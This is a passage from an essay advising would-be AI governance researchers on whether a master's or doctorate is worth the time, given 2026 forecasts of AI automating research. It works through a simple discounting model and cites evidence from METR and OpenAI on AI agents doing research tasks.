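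This could reflect a real change of interests, since GovAI now does a lot of economic research, or GovAI could be describing its old concern in terms ministers prefer. If its interests have changed, a donor or fellow who cares mainly about extinction should check how much of the work still addresses that risk. If only the wording has changed, GovAI is doing what Horizon's critics complained about, and a journalist who finds an old mission statement could easily write a story about the difference.

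Being more open about money would help with several of these problems. GovAI's report lists its three main donors but not the amount each gave. Publishing the amounts would let a legislator judge how independent the advice is, though people like Sacks could quote those figures too.

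## Is there still time to build such a career?

A student who starts a two-year master's degree in 2027 will finish in 2029, and one who starts a six-year doctorate will finish in 2033. Some forecasters expect AI to automate most AI research before either date. When 80,000 Hours interviewed its co-founder Benjamin Todd about his new book of the same name, the host mentioned a joke that the title should be *8,000 Hours* (about four years of full-time work) because the next few years could be so crucial.

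### When forecasters expect AI to do the research

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Forecasters choose different levels, which partly explains why their dates differ. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has often used the "automated coder", meaning AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

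In November 2026 the group became more alarmed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. A company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work, which would include AI governance research, before 2028.

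OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). This is a company's target, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast by someone with no commercial stake. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, February 2026) used deliberately conservative assumptions.

Many AI researchers have expected a much longer wait. In large surveys, their median estimate for when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers has been around the middle of the century. But the best-known surveys came before the evidence that alarmed forecasters in autumn 2026.

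The most influential piece of that evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation of how Anthropic develops its models. METR estimated that the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. From these findings, Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

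Either AI research really changed that quickly or the estimate is too high, and outsiders can't easily tell which. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI released more data later that month and found a much smaller effect. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that OpenAI's models had improved by 16.4 points a year on a similar index since August 2025. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimated for frontier models since late 2024.

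Sceptics also point out that recent progress depended on huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. This is sensible advice for anyone choosing a career, because forecasters who moved their dates by about a year in one autumn could easily move them again soon after a student starts a course.

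### A degree first, or a job now?

Suppose AI governance research can affect the outcome only for a limited period, which has the same chance of ending each year. Someone can start work now, or spend two years on a degree and then produce more per year.

If the yearly chance is 15%, the period has a 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% chance of still being open when the student graduates. If it is, the graduate can expect as many useful years from then on as somebody who starts today. To make up for the 28% chance of being too late, the graduate has to produce 1 ÷ 0.7225 = 1.38 times as much per year, or 38% more. In general:

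output needed, compared with starting now = 1 ÷ (1 − yearly chance that the period ends)^(years of study)

| Yearly chance that the period ends | Time until it has even odds of being over | Gain needed from a two-year degree | Gain needed from a six-year doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 11% | 36% |
| 15% | 4.3 years | 38% | 165% |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 104% | 750% |

The surveys of AI researchers give a median date of around 2050, which corresponds to a chance of about 3% a year, so a two-year degree would have to raise someone's output by only 6% to make up for the delay. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, and thinks the work stops mattering once AI can do AI research, should use an annual chance well above 30%. At 50% a year, the degree would have to quadruple their output.

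Uncertainty about the speed of AI makes the degree look better than a single middle estimate would. For example, someone who thinks the 5% and 30% cases are equally likely needs a gain of about 19% from the degree, compared with 47% if the true figure were the average, 17.5%. The required gain is lower because they can expect 20 useful years in the slow case and only about three in the fast one, so most of their expected work is in the slow case. This counts every year equally. If a year's work matters ten times as much in the fast case, perhaps because governments will make all the big decisions at once, the gain has to be about 55%.

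An 80,000 Hours adviser did a similar calculation around the start of 2023, in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, six years later, and a 91% chance that it had not yet arrived. Delaying a career by six years would therefore keep 41 ÷ 91 = 45% of its value, and would be worthwhile if it made the person a little more than twice as effective. The adviser thought such forecasts too unreliable to take literally, and concluded that a person's fit for a PhD mattered far more than timelines.

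One reader accepted that fit mattered but replied that shorter timelines should still raise the standard for doing a PhD, so that fewer people do one. This seems right. Fit may decide whether a doctorate doubles a given person's productivity, but by the table's figures, doubling it might be plenty at 5% a year and far too little at 30%. Someone who started a six-year PhD when the adviser was writing would finish about ten months after OpenAI's target date.

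### What the calculation leaves out

In the model, students produce nothing. Doctoral students do produce research, though, and the adviser thought a PhD was usually more like an entry-level research job than several more years of school. Studying therefore means giving up less research than in the model. But people also improve by working, so a degree has to teach them more than two years of experience would.

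People without the right qualifications also can't start in some posts now. According to 80,000 Hours' guide *The US AI policy landscape*, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff under Biden had degrees from Ivy League universities. Congressional offices often ask only for a bachelor's degree and may promote people faster, so the guide suggests them to people who expect the most important decisions to be made within three to five years.

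Governments make decisions at an uneven rate. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A student in the middle of a degree would have had little chance to influence it. But when COVID-19 arrived, officials turned to people who had worked on biosecurity for years. Because these opportunities are unpredictable, it helps both to be in a position to influence policy early and to know the subject well, and two years of study helps only with the knowledge.

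Some governance work will probably still matter after AI automates AI research. Governments would have to decide who controls the new systems and whether to let companies build even stronger ones. But if AI could write better policy reports than any person, a researcher's influence would come mostly from their position and the people who trusted them. This is a reason to join an institution before then.

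The yearly chance also depends partly on governance. Paul Christiano, who formerly led safety work at the US government's AI centre, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later if they need to. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster progress within a year or two if they don't. If people already working in the field brought about a slowdown, today's students would have more time.

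### Will AI do the research itself?

Most of the evidence on AI's ability to do research comes from companies that build AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how well its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, do the work of its research staff. OpenAI estimates that in October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

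The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. AI governance researchers do little of either. Their work is closer to communication and analysis, for which TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives success rates of 69% and 58%. These rates are OpenAI's own estimates, and its staff may have assigned different tasks as the agents improved.

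There seems to be no comparable measurement for AI governance research, but one can consider which parts of a particular project AI could do. For Luca Righetti's study of bioterrorism, AI could probably have searched the literature on terrorist plots, found the statistics on biology graduates, written the simulation code and produced a first draft, all much faster than he did. Someone would still have had to check the results, because work that AI agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar.

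Righetti's interviews with experts would have been harder for AI to replace. He was also accountable for deciding which details were too dangerous to publish.

METR's study of Anthropic depended even more on trust and access. Anthropic had to let the researchers in and agree with them on what could become public. Since readers couldn't see the main evidence, they had to decide whether to trust the people who had. Mother Jones reports that one co-author declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR now requires anyone in this position to withdraw. A legislator can question a researcher about such a conflict of interest, but can't hold an AI system responsible in the same way.

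Judgement may not remain an advantage for as long as trust does. OpenAI's researchers said people had come up with most of the key ideas behind its recent models, and they still thought they were better than AI at choosing what to study. One of them wasn't at all confident that this would last.

There may be fewer jobs even if people keep some of the tasks. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Todd for 80,000 Hours, summarises Todd's argument that partial automation often increases employment at first. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on work that AI can do, and their numbers have risen. Cash machines halved the number of staff each American bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers grew for 20 years before online banking reduced it.

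AI governance research may not follow this pattern. If AI helps a think tank write three times as many reports, committee staff and other officials still won't have more time to read them. Todd favours work that society could use far more of, which in AI governance is more likely to mean testing models and checking companies' claims than summarising documents. Employers who spoke to MATS already expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work. A student who spends two years learning literature reviews and basic data analysis could graduate with skills that employers no longer pay much for.

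### From graduate school to three months

Around 2021, the usual advice to would-be AI governance researchers was that the jobs typically required someone who could get into a top-ten graduate school in a relevant subject. They were also advised to expect to spend their first few years learning about the issues, meeting people and doing research before pushing for any particular policy.

By May 2026, after 80,000 Hours had made AI its main focus, Todd was describing how to move into AI risk work within months. He recommends reading 11 essential pieces on AI and taking a BlueDot course, then deciding which kind of role fits. He then suggests asking people at the organisations you want to join what to do over the next three months to become the best candidate. In the meantime, he recommends applying widely and finishing one real project to show employers.

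This advice suits some jobs better than others. Todd was talking about operations, communications, policy and government when he said people could get in within a couple of months. An experienced accountant or press officer already has most of the skills and needs to learn about AI, whereas a new researcher has to learn the subject and prove that they can do research. Three months may be enough to prepare a good fellowship application, but it is an optimistic timetable for getting a research job, given how many people apply.

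For research, 80,000 Hours still says that a master's degree or doctorate can be useful, but it suggests a quicker test first. You can write a response to existing work on AI policy, put it on a blog and ask people whose judgement you respect for comments. If after a month or so the feedback isn't good and you don't seem to be making progress, it advises against spending much more time researching alone. You might still do better in a fellowship or a graduate programme, where you would have a supervisor and colleagues.

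Todd describes three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau that lasts decades, and thinks the right one to plan for depends partly on career stage. A senior official can influence decisions in 2027 and would give that up by going back to university. A new graduate would have little influence in 2027 either way, so they lose less by preparing for the 2030s.

People already on a course face a different choice from those who haven't started. At a 15% yearly chance that the period ends, a student with one year left needs the qualification to raise their output by only 18% to justify finishing, less than half of what someone starting a two-year course needs. Current students can also leave if the evidence for a fast transition gets stronger, whereas someone who turns down a place may have to wait a year for another.
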